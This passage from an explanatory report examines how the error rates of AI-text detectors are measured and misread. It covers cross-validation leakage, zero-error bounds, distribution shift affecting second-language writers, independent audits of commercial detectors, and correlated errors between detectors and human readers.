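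Cross-validation also has to account for groups other than people, such as related collections of videos. In *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026) used 22 collections, some of which share the same people and genuine footage. One way of combining several detectors seemed 2.6 points better than simpler methods when the researchers held out one type of fake but left genuine videos from the same collection in the training data. The advantage disappeared when they held out whole families of related collections. A later audit found that a collection they had treated as separate shared 48 genuine videos with another.

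For an AI-text detector, the groups could be authors, assignments or AI models. If a researcher produces AI texts by having a chatbot rewrite human ones, each original also belongs in the same fold as its rewrite.

If a test item is a copy of a training item, the detector can repeat the label it was given in training, so the result doesn't show how well it handles new items. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 standard data sets for classifying time series (sequences of measurements). In 17 of them, at least one test series was identical to a training series, and in one of these, copies made up 67 of the 180 test items. Another 24 data sets had problems with shared sources, and 65 lacked the information needed to check for such problems.

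Researchers should remove copies before they split the data. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity and a cutoff. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for checking biomedical data, found 33,885 pairs of gene-expression profiles with a similarity above 0.995 (the maximum is 1) on opposite sides of a split in a deliberately careless analysis. In student essays, near-copies might come from a shared template or from two drafts of one paper.

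Duplicates affect some models more than others. When Roth added copies of test items to the training data, the effect was largest in models that can memorise single examples, such as decision trees, and smallest in very simple models. This is a reason for concern about large neural networks, although Roth did not test any.

### Choosing the winner on the test data

Developers usually train many versions of a detector and keep the best. If they choose it by its test results, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a detector, each with a true false positive rate of 1%, and tests them all on 500 human-written texts. Each version should flag about five. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 56% chance that at least one version flags no more than one text. The company could then advertise a false positive rate of 0.2% or less for a detector that is no better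 than the other 19.

Roth measured the effect using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen target item scores higher than a randomly chosen item from the other class. Picking the best of ten model configurations by test results gave an AUC 0.040 higher, on average, than picking one at random. For data sets of typical size, around 1,900 items, Roth attributes about 90% of that gain to luck. With 10,000 items the gain is similar, but about 90% of it reflects real differences between the models. Rescaling the inputs with averages from the whole data set, a mistake textbooks often warn about, made almost no difference.

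Choosing a threshold raises the same problem. A developer can set it just above the highest score among 500 human-written texts and truthfully report no false positives on those texts. That choice guarantees the result, but a new human-written text from the same source would still have about a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding the threshold.

Nested cross-validation avoids this by separating choosing from scoring. With the same 1,000 texts, the researcher sets aside an outer fold of 200 and runs a second, inner cross-validation on the other 800 to compare models and thresholds. The researcher then trains the winner on all 800 and runs it once on the outer fold, and does the same for each of the other four outer folds. The average describes the whole procedure, including the selection, and the winner may differ from fold to fold. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which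 corrects the width of confidence intervals.)

Significance tests need the same precaution. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated data with no real pattern, had a computer choose the best of eight methods, and tested whether the chosen method beat chance. A test that treated this method as the only candidate gave false positives in 24% of runs, when the rate should have been 5%. Repeating the whole selection inside the test lowered the rate to 4%. These percentages are rough because each setting had only 25 to 30 runs.

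The strictest safeguard is a locked final test. Before development begins, somebody puts a set of labelled items out of the developers' reach, and the developers run the finished detector on it once. If they adjust the detector after seeing the result and run it again, the set has become part of development and they need a new one. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that modelling competitions work this way, with a third party holding the test data, whereas most scientists can see all of their data while they build a model. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar precaution for software that looks for lies in people's statements, with researchers publishing the plan in advance, freezing the trained model, and then collecting new data to test it.

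### Reading zero errors

Suppose a detector passes a locked test without a single false flag. Its true false positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no false flags among n independent human-written texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

| Human-written texts tested, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
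|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

If the true rate were above 0.6%, fewer than 5% of tests with 500 texts would produce no false flags. Concluding from this that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.6% would be another version of the prosecutor's fallacy. To support a claim of one false flag in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 relevant texts with no false flags. A single false flag among them raises the requirement to about 47,000. AI-written texts do not count towards the total, because they cannot be falsely flagged.

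If the false positive rate is at the 0.6% bound and the detection rate is 85%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 142. At a base rate of 2%, a flag then has a 74% chance of being right. A detector with no false flags in 500 test texts could therefore still be wrong in about a quarter of the cases where it flags a student's work.

Some common ways of computing an interval for the error rate fail when the test results contain no errors. The bootstrap, for example, draws many new samples from the results and measures how much the error rate varies among them. If the results contain no errors, neither do the samples, so the interval runs from zero to zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of small samples and success rates near 100% by adding a few imaginary results, called pseudo-counts.

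### Why clustered items count for less

The 3/n bound also assumes that the texts are independent. If 50 students each contribute ten essays, the test contains 500 essays but only 50 writing styles. In the extreme case, where the detector treats all of a student's essays alike, the test amounts to 50 observations and the upper bound is 6%. Real data usually fall somewhere between. Statisticians often estimate an effective sample size as

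n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of items per person and ρ measures how strongly the results for one person's items agree, from 0 (no more than for strangers) to 1 (completely). With ten essays per student and ρ = 0.3, the 500 essays are worth about 135 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 2.2%.

Ignoring this can produce false findings. In Alve's simulations, each person contributed between 8 and 30 similar records, and there was again no real effect. A test that treated the records as independent reported an effect in 70% to 80% of runs, against an intended 5%. Adding more people did not lower that rate. One of Alve's real data sets had 1,938 records of smartphone use from only 38 students, seven of whom had reached the cutoff on a depression questionnaire. The model identified one of the seven, a detection rate of 14%, with an interval from 0% to 43%.

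### Wrong labels

Mislabeled test data can distort a detector's measured error rates. Suppose a university tests a detector on 1,000 essays that students say they wrote themselves, but AI wrote 30 of them. The detector catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, so it flags 24 of the 30 and about 5 of the other 970. Because the university treats every essay as human-written, it counts all 29 flags as false positives and reports a rate of 2.9%, almost six times the true one.

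Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. If the people labelling the essays, like the detector, tend to mistake formulaic human prose for AI writing, they will record some of its false flags as correct. Removing human essays that look suspicious also makes the detector look better. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar error in research on autism, where leaving out borderline cases probably made the results too optimistic because those cases are often the hardest to diagnose.

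Research on human lying shows that good labels can be hard to get. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports on software that detects lies in text, and only 36 used statements that the researchers could fully verify. Many others told participants to lie or be truthful and assumed that they complied. Compared with using verifiable statements, assuming compliance was associated with accuracy 5.7 percentage points higher, and inferring the truth from something like a judge's decision was associated with accuracy 5.2 points lower.

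Correct labels can mislead too, if the two classes come from different places. A popular collection of hotel reviews takes its genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and its fake ones from paid online workers. A program can do well on it by recognising where a review came from. Of the 289 reports, 74 used data of this kind.

For AI-text detectors, text written before language models were common is a safer source of human examples. An essay submitted to a university in 2015 cannot have come from ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. The date has to be reliable, and an early cutoff is better because a few people had access to capable language models before ChatGPT's release. But if all the human essays are from 2015 and all the AI essays are recent, the detector may learn to tell old topics from new ones, so researchers should have the AI answer the old assignments. Researchers also can't use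 old essays to measure how often the detector wrongly flags today's students, whose writing may have changed.

### What the folds cannot show

Cross-validation shuffles a collection into folds, which ensures that the test items resemble the training items. It therefore estimates how a detector would perform on more items of the same kind, but cannot establish that a particular student's essay is one of them. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 6,136 lie-detection models, of which 47% had cross-validation results but only 24% had been tested on a different data set. The predicted accuracy was 81.1% under cross-validation and 76.4% on different data.

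McCarthy and colleagues tested the effect of one such difference by trying their system on an iPhone model that they had left out of the training data. Cllr rose by 0.04 on average and by 0.19 in the worst case, distinguishing a car journey from a ride up in a lift. Changing where the person carried the phone made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that anyone using the method in casework would have to judge its quality case by case. They could measure the effect of an unfamiliar phone only because they had four phone models. A university can similarly hold out one course or one AI model from its test collection, but it cannot measure the effect of a course or an AI model that isn't in the collection.

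## Do error rates from a test hold for the case at hand?

A detector's error rates come from a particular collection of texts, and the essay in dispute may be unlike any of them. Distribution shift is a difference between the items used to test a detector and the items people later run it on. For example, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a simple AI-text detector on Czech newspapers, magazines and books, along with AI-written counterparts. It wrongly flagged 1% of new human-written texts from the same collection, but 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, which predate ChatGPT.

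Part of the reason may be that people write some genres predictably. Al Ali and colleagues also measured how hard each text was for a language model to predict. In the training collection, human-written texts averaged 3.30 on their scale and AI-written ones 2.14. The human-written abstracts averaged 2.34, much closer to the AI texts. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because it correlated only weakly with the detector's scores. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study in which the literature review sections of academic papers were especially prone to false positives, presumably because their style is formulaic.

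A detector can give a very high score and still be wrong about a kind of writing it wasn't trained on. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard text classifier on nine kinds of writing and tested it on a tenth, rotating through all ten. The classifier gave many human-written texts of the unfamiliar kind a near-certain AI score. Training on more collections helped, but the classifier still did worse on unfamiliar writing. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) also found that trained detectors did very well on familiar kinds of text and much worse on others.

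For an accused student, a rise in the false positive rate can matter more than a fall in the detection rate. In the running example, with a base rate of 20%, a flag is right 95.5% of the time. If a new language model lowers the detection rate from 85% to 34%, a flag is still right about 89% of the time. If an unfamiliar genre raises the false positive rate from 1% to 10%, a flag is right only 68% of the time.

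### The Chicago audit

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), from the University of Chicago, is one of the larger independent tests of commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a counterpart to every passage. They then tested three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram) and an older open-source one, RoBERTa.

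The table shows the share of human-written passages that each detector flagged. It combines the published rates for each genre, weighted by the number of passages.

| Length group | Human-written passages | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (product and restaurant reviews) | 300 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 38% |
| Medium (blogs and news) | 500 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 73% |
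| Long (novel excerpts and résumés) | 1,192 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 56% |

All three commercial detectors made more errors on short passages. A short text contains less evidence, so a few unusual phrases can change its score.

These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each detector's threshold for each genre to best separate these same texts. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, and a university could not have known either value in advance. The results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 are more useful. At that threshold, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human-written passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%.

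Pangram falsely flagged none of 1,992 passages, which gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on its false positive rate by the 3/n rule. But half of those passages are excerpts from novels. The bound is 1% for the 300 short passages alone and 0.6% for the 500 medium ones.

At the same threshold, the detection rate depended on which model wrote the text. Originality.ai missed 3% of the passages by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. Pangram missed 1% to 3% of each model's passages.

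Jabarian and Imas also tested about 160 human-written passages of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of the restaurant reviews and none of the blogs or news. It missed 22% of the very short news items written by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%. Those rates are probably two and four passages out of nine, since all the published miss rates for this group are multiples of one ninth. Originality.ai rejected some of the passages as too short, which may be the best response.

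The audit is good evidence that Pangram's false positive rate was low across several very different genres. But the genres did not include student essays, and the results are not broken down by the writer's first language. The human-written passages also came from public collections, so the companies could have trained their detectors on some of them.

### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors. It used 495 human-written passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 established authors. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one set of passages from a plain request and another in the style of a particular author.

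| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI text, missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style-imitating AI text, missed (of 297) | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Style-imitating fiction, missed (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Style-imitating blog posts, missed (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Style-imitating scientific writing, missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

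The detectors caught nearly all the plainly prompted text but missed between 24% and 29% of the scientific writing that imitated an author. Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, missing 16 of 33. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for that miss rate runs from about 33% to 65%. Deliberate disguise can also lower detection rates, so if an author had a reason to hide AI use, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

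In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction, which gives a false positive rate of 10% for that genre. In the Chicago audit, the same company's detector wrongly flagged about two of 1,992 passages at the fixed threshold, although 1,000 came from novels. The two tests used different versions of the detector, different rules for counting a flag and different kinds of fiction (pre-2000 novels in Chicago, mostly short fiction at Epoch AI). Any of these differences could explain the gap. Someone accused over a short story would want to know which test was closer to their case.

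The false positive rates of zero for Pangram and GPTZero also call for some caution. If the 495 human-written passages were independent, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.6%. But each author contributed five passages, and if a detector gives the same result for all five, the bound is 3%.

### Writers working in a second language

The best-known case of distribution shift in AI-text detection comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023). The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

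Liang and colleagues attributed the detectors' mistakes on TOEFL essays to the narrower range of words that people tend to use in a second language, which makes each word easier for a language model to predict. An experiment described in Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), supported this explanation. The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had enriched their vocabulary, and more American essays after it had simplified theirs.

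Those detectors are now out of date. When Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays, it wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is a big improvement, but if the detection rate stays at 85%, a false positive rate of 23% gives a likelihood ratio of only 3.7. Predictability barely correlated with Plagramme's scores on these essays, so something else must have caused the errors.

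The same researchers found no consistent bias against second-language writers of Czech. Plagramme wrongly flagged 2 of 100 essays by learners of Czech and 1 of 100 essays by native-speaking children. Learners' many grammatical errors make their text harder to predict, and the researchers suggest that in Czech this outweighs the effect of a smaller vocabulary.

First language may not have caused the gap in the English essays, because the two groups also differed in age and writing task. This uncertainty matters less for a panel judging a TOEFL-style essay, because a false positive rate of 23% on such essays weakens the flag whatever the cause.

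### Help with editing

Comparing the same text before and after editing avoids the problem of mismatched groups. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent to a professional English editing service, each in its original and its edited version. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on them. On the unedited documents from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as human-written, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. (The researchers rescaled every detector's scores and applied one fixed threshold, which probably explains some of the extreme values.)

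Editing by a person lowered the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Heavier editing tended to produce larger changes, though the amount of editing explained only a small part of the variation. One of the three authors works for the editing service, and the study did not include commercial detectors. The results still give a panel reason to ask whether anyone edited the essay and whether the detector's test included edited texts.

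Help from a chatbot has a much stronger effect. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study of letters to a journal in which detection software flagged at most 3% of the originals, but 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. If a university allows this kind of help, flags caused by it are errors, and a false positive rate measured on unpolished writing greatly understates the risk that students who used it will be wrongly flagged.

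### New models, new versions and changing prose

A detector's performance can also change when new language models are released. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts rewritten by GPT 5.4, which OpenAI had released in March 2026. Pangram classified only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it had been nearly perfect on text from older models. Its detection rate rose significantly after version 3.3.2 came out in May. A test result therefore describes one version of a detector on the language models available at the time.

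A new version of a detector can also change the false positive rate, so a university should not assume that a test result from 2025 still holds. A university that flagged an essay in March and reruns it in June may be using a different detector under the same name.

Human writing changes as well, but this is harder to measure because few recent texts are certain to have been written without AI help. Ren and colleagues therefore used older texts. They trained a detector on human-written scientific abstracts from 2010 and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on abstracts from later years. Its false positive rate for single sentences rose from 14% in 2010 to 27% in 2020, before chatbots could have influenced the writing. A method that also learned from unlabelled new text kept the rate at about 10%. Single sentences are much harder to classify than whole essays, so these rates do not apply to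 essays. The rise is still a reason not to rely indefinitely on tests that use old human writing.

### Vendors' rates and independent ones

Vendors usually report better figures than independent researchers do, but the two seldom test the same texts. Pangram reported catching 99.5% of text by GPT 5.4 around the time Ren and colleagues measured 34%. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggested that text length, the prompt and the kind of writing might have contributed. Both figures may be accurate for the texts that were tested.

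On human-written text, Pangram's low claimed rates fit the independent results better, since neither the Chicago audit at the fixed threshold nor Epoch AI found any false flags. Fewer results are available for second-language writers. GradPilot's *AI detector false positive rates compared*, a secondary compilation, lists Pangram's claim of no false flags on the TOEFL essays from 2023. Even if that is right, 91 essays are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as about 3%, and the essays were already well known when Pangram ran its test. The compilation also lists Turnitin's own figure of about 1.4% for second-language English texts of 300 words or more. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its suggested 300-word minimum.

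The average false positive rate can also be much lower than the rate for a particular group. Suppose second-language writers wrote 10% of the essays in a vendor's test, and the detector wrongly flagged 5.5% of their essays and 0.5% of the rest. The vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1%. At a university where second-language writers submit 40% of the essays, the overall rate would be 2.5%, and the rate for second-language writers would still be 5.5%. In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Anh Do advises universities to read a vendor's rate against their own share of international students, which is sensible but requires separate rates for each group. Do, who runs an education technology company, also cites a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine student assignments. That result is encouraging and puts an upper bound of about 1.9% on the false positive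 rate.

### Valid in general and valid as applied

Forensic scientists have dealt with the same problem for years. A 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) distinguished two kinds of validity for methods such as comparing fingerprints or bite marks. A method has *foundational validity* if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and have measured its error rates. *Validity as applied* requires that the examiner in the particular case can use the method reliably, has done so, and claims no more than the studies support. PCAST also wanted examiners to show that the samples in those studies were relevant to the facts of the case.

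The Chicago audit is evidence of the first kind for Pangram, at least for the version and genres it tested. It cannot show that a university used the detector properly on one student's 200-word lab report.

Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, call for tests under conditions that reflect those of the case. Suppose the police have a threatening phone call from a noisy street and a clear recording of a suspect's interview. A test that compares clear recordings with each other would probably make the voice comparison system look too good. The examiner should test it on pairs that each combine a noisy call with a clear interview, using speakers from the relevant population. Some pairs should come from the same speaker and some from different speakers, so that the test measures both kinds of error. Similarly, face recognition results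 for good portraits may not hold for a blurred still from a security camera.

The test only has to match the case in the features that are likely to affect the error rates. Requiring an exact match would rule out all evidence, because no test matches a case exactly. For AI-text detectors, the studies above suggest that the features that matter include length, genre, the writer's first language, editing and the language model that the student might have used.

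### The record to ask for

To judge whether a test matches the case, a panel needs to know what the test covered and how the university ran the detector. It should ask for at least the following, shown with an imaginary example.

| What to ask for | Example |
|---|---|
| Detector version | Version 4.1, run on 12 May |
| Threshold | 0.9, which the university set before the term began |
| Input quality and length | 740 words from the student's original file, without the reference list |
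| Most similar tested group | Literature reviews of 600 to 1,000 words by second-language undergraduates |
| Size of that group | 200 human-written reviews by 200 students, and 100 by current AI models |
| Errors in that group | 6 human-written reviews flagged, 20 AI-written ones missed |

Small differences in the input text can change a detector's error rate. Another of the detectors that Al Ali and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 28% of essays by native-speaking Czech children. The files contained non-breaking spaces, which look the same as ordinary spaces on a screen. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the detector wrongly flagged 58% of the same essays. A panel should therefore know whether somebody copied the text out of a PDF, scanned it or removed parts of it.

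The panel can use the last two rows to work out how likely a flag is to be right. The false positive rate is 6 in 200, or 3%, and the detection rate is 80%, so the likelihood ratio is about 27. At a base rate of 20%, a flag is right about 87% of the time. The 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. At the upper end, the likelihood ratio is 12.5 and a flag is right about 76% of the time. If the panel had relied on the running example's false positive rate of 1% and detection rate of 85%, it would have concluded that a flag is right 95.5% of the time.

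### When nobody has tested a similar group

If no test covers texts like the one in dispute, the false positive rate and the likelihood ratio for that text are unknown. The panel then has no basis for using the vendor's average, or for telling the student that the detector is 99% accurate. The flag may still be correct and have some value as evidence.

Results from other groups can still give a rough idea of how reliable a flag might be. In the running example, a false positive rate of 23%, like Plagramme's on the TOEFL essays, would cut the share of flags that are right from 95.5% to 48%. If the panel would act at 95.5% but not at 48%, it can't decide the case on the flag alone. The false positive rate could also be higher than the worst result from another group, as the Czech thesis abstracts show.

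A better option is for the university to test the detector on essays from the same course that predate capable language models, if it has them, using the same version and threshold. The test should preferably use one essay per student and include students with a language background similar to that of the student in question. Even a small test can reveal a high false positive rate. If the true rate were 23%, the chance of seeing no false flags in 20 essays would be about 0.5%. The university should also have current AI models answer the same assignment, to measure the detection rate.

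If the university has no suitable essays, the panel should record the false positive rate as unknown. The flag may still be a reason to look at the student's drafts or discuss the essay with them, but the panel should not give a figure for how reliable the flag is.

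## What counts as an independent check on a detector's verdict?

A panel that is unsure about a flagged essay may run it through a second detector or ask a colleague to read it. Police with a face match may show the photograph to a witness. Agreement between the two results adds little if the second check tends to go wrong in the same cases as the detector, even though it makes the case look much stronger.

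### When two results multiply

Suppose two detectors both flag an essay, and each has the running example's detection rate of 85% and false positive rate of 1%. Write F1 and F2 for the two flags. The likelihood ratio of the pair is

P(F1 and F2 given A) / P(F1 and F2 given H) = [P(F1 given A) / P(F1 given H)] × [P(F2 given A and F1) / P(F2 given H and F1)]

The first factor is 85. The second factor covers only essays that the first detector flagged. It is the share of the AI-written ones that the second detector also flags, divided by the share of the human-written ones it also flags. If the first detector's flag makes no difference to those shares, the second factor is also 85, and the combined ratio is 85 × 85 = 7,225.

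Two detectors are conditionally independent if, among the AI-written essays and separately among the human-written ones, an error by one does not change the chance of an error by the other. Two accurate detectors agree on most essays because both are usually right, so frequent agreement does not mean that their errors are related. That would require them to make mistakes on the same essays more often than chance would predict.

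Now suppose the second detector repeats half of the first one's false flags, and both detectors flag the same 80% of AI-written essays. Both then flag the same 0.5% of human-written essays, so the likelihood ratio when both flag an essay is 80 / 0.5 = 160. The table gives the ratio for each combination of results.

| Result | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the essay | 7,225 | 160 |
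| Only the first flags it | 12.9 | 10 |
| Neither flags it | 0.023 | 0.10 |

At a base rate of 2%, one flag gives a 63% probability that AI wrote the essay. A second flag raises this to 99.3% if the errors are independent, but only to 77% if they overlap as above. Running the same version of the same detector again normally adds no new evidence.

### Why detectors make the same mistakes

Detectors trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. If two companies train their detectors on the same public collection, and it has few essays by second-language students, both detectors may treat those students' style as machine-like.

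Some human-written essays are also hard for almost any detector to classify correctly. Suppose 5% of human-written essays are very formulaic, and each of two detectors wrongly flags 20% of those and none of the others. Each detector then has an overall false positive rate of 1%. Even if their errors are unrelated within the formulaic group, both detectors flag 4% of that group. That is 0.2% of all human-written essays, 20 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent across all essays. For an essay that is plainly formulaic, two flags have a likelihood ratio of only about 18.

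The TOEFL essays that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 fit this pattern. The seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 61% on the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have unanimously flagged about 3 essays, but they unanimously flagged 18. Two essays passed all seven detectors, compared with about 0.1 expected if the errors were independent.

Detectors built in different ways can provide a more independent check. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared two such detectors on 1.77 million English-language webpages from before 2022, which they treated as human-written. Open Pangram, a freely available relative of the commercial detector, was trained on labelled texts. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models and needs no labelled examples. The two detectors flagged the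 same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so their false flags were essentially unrelated on these pages.

The two detectors' errors may still overlap on some kinds of page, even if they look independent on average across the web. Binoculars made more mistakes on short pages and open Pangram on long ones, which could offset, in the average, a tendency to err together on pages of the same length. The TOEFL essays came from one group whose writing is hard to classify, while the webpages were of every kind. A panel therefore can't assume that detectors that were independent on webpages are also independent on a second-language student's essay.

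The detectors tended to miss the same AI-written texts. Visokay and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between the two detectors' flags on RAID, a standard test collection (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The correlation was 0.43 for open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 4, which come from the same developer. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI-written texts that the open version missed, compared with 4% of those the open version caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their main analysis because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

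Two detectors also check the same text, so uploading the wrong file affects both results. Suppose an instructor mistakenly uploads an AI-written file for one innocent student in 10,000. Even if the detectors are otherwise independent, this mistake cuts the ratio for two flags from 7,225 to about 4,200.

### Detectors that disagree

An accused student may respond to a flag by presenting clean results from other detectors. A weak detector fails to flag most AI-written essays as well as most human-written ones, so a clean result such as "0% AI" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and may be very little evidence that a human wrote the essay.

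Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested several detectors on articles by different language models. At a setting that produced no false flags, Binoculars caught 97% of the articles by GPT-4o, 10% of those by o1-pro, a more advanced model, and none of those o1-pro wrote under instructions designed to evade detection. Each rate comes from only 30 AI-written articles. A clean result therefore has a ratio of about 0.03 for GPT-4o, 0.9 for o1-pro and 1 for the disguised articles. If a student could have used a model like o1-pro, a clean result from Binoculars would lower a flag's ratio only from 85 to about 77.

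A clean result from a strong detector can be much stronger evidence. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022. The open version had wrongly flagged 1,593 of them, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those. Pangram 4 also missed only 4% of the RAID texts that the open version had caught, so a clean result from it after a flag from the open version has a likelihood ratio of about 0.04. This would divide the odds against the author by about 25. But RAID contains mostly text by models from around 2023, and a clean result would mean much less for text like the GPT 5.4 abstracts, because an earlier version of Pangram caught only 34% of them.

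Disagreement may also mean that an essay is partly AI-written. Visokay and colleagues tested both detectors on 258 texts that people had written with language models. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%, so the two disagreed on about 60%. Editing can also make detectors disagree, because it raises some detectors' scores and lowers others'. However, Park and colleagues found a change large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of their 13 detectors.

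A panel needs to know about every detector that anyone ran on the essay. If an instructor runs five independent detectors with the running example's rates, at least one will flag a human-written essay about 4.9% of the time. If the accusation mentions only the flag, the panel would assume a likelihood ratio of 85, but the actual ratio is about 20. Similarly, a student who submits only the most favorable of five reports makes the evidence of human authorship look stronger than it is.

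### Experienced readers

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. Russell and colleagues paid readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle. The readers worked through five batches of 60, giving each article a label, a confidence rating and a paragraph of reasons. The researchers gave them no training or feedback.

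Four readers who did not use language models for writing judged only the first batch. They labelled 57% of the AI-written articles as AI, but also 52% of the human-written ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used language models for writing did far better over all 300 articles.

| | AI-written articles detected | Human-written articles wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio |
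|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 14.5 |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 7.3 |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 30 |
| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 16 |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 70 |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | about 50 or more |

The majority misclassified one of 300 articles. It wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2% on its false positive rate, which implies a likelihood ratio of at least about 50.

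Individual readers were much less dependable. Reader 3 caught none of the disguised o1-pro articles, and reader 1 wrongly flagged 23% of the human-written articles in the same batch. The researchers recruited the other four experts to resemble the first, who had done almost perfectly on a trial batch, so the five do not represent all heavy ChatGPT users. All the human-written articles were published journalism. An instructor who feels able to spot AI writing in student essays could be as good as reader 5 or as poor as the non-users, and the instructor's confidence is not a reliable way to tell which.

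A reader's errors may also overlap with a detector's, since both judge the same finished text. The experts most often pointed to words that AI overuses, such as "crucial", and to formulaic sentences. If a student naturally writes that way, both the reader and the detector could mistake the student's work for AI text. But unlike most detectors, a reader can give reasons that the student can dispute.

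### Seeing the machine's verdict first

A reader who already knows the detector's result is a less independent check on it. Most experiments on this effect use faces, which are hard to match even without a machine's influence. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, people checking lists of candidates from commercial software made mistakes on about half of the lists, and passport officers who did this work every day were no better than students. Specialists did better on a similar test in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, where accuracy was 69% for forensic examiners, 76% for people with exceptional face recognition ability and 46% for students.

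Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with a label such as "same" or "different" already on the screen. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. The form of the verdict may matter too. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people who saw only a yes-or-no verdict leaned towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs, although they were as accurate overall as people who saw the similarity score.

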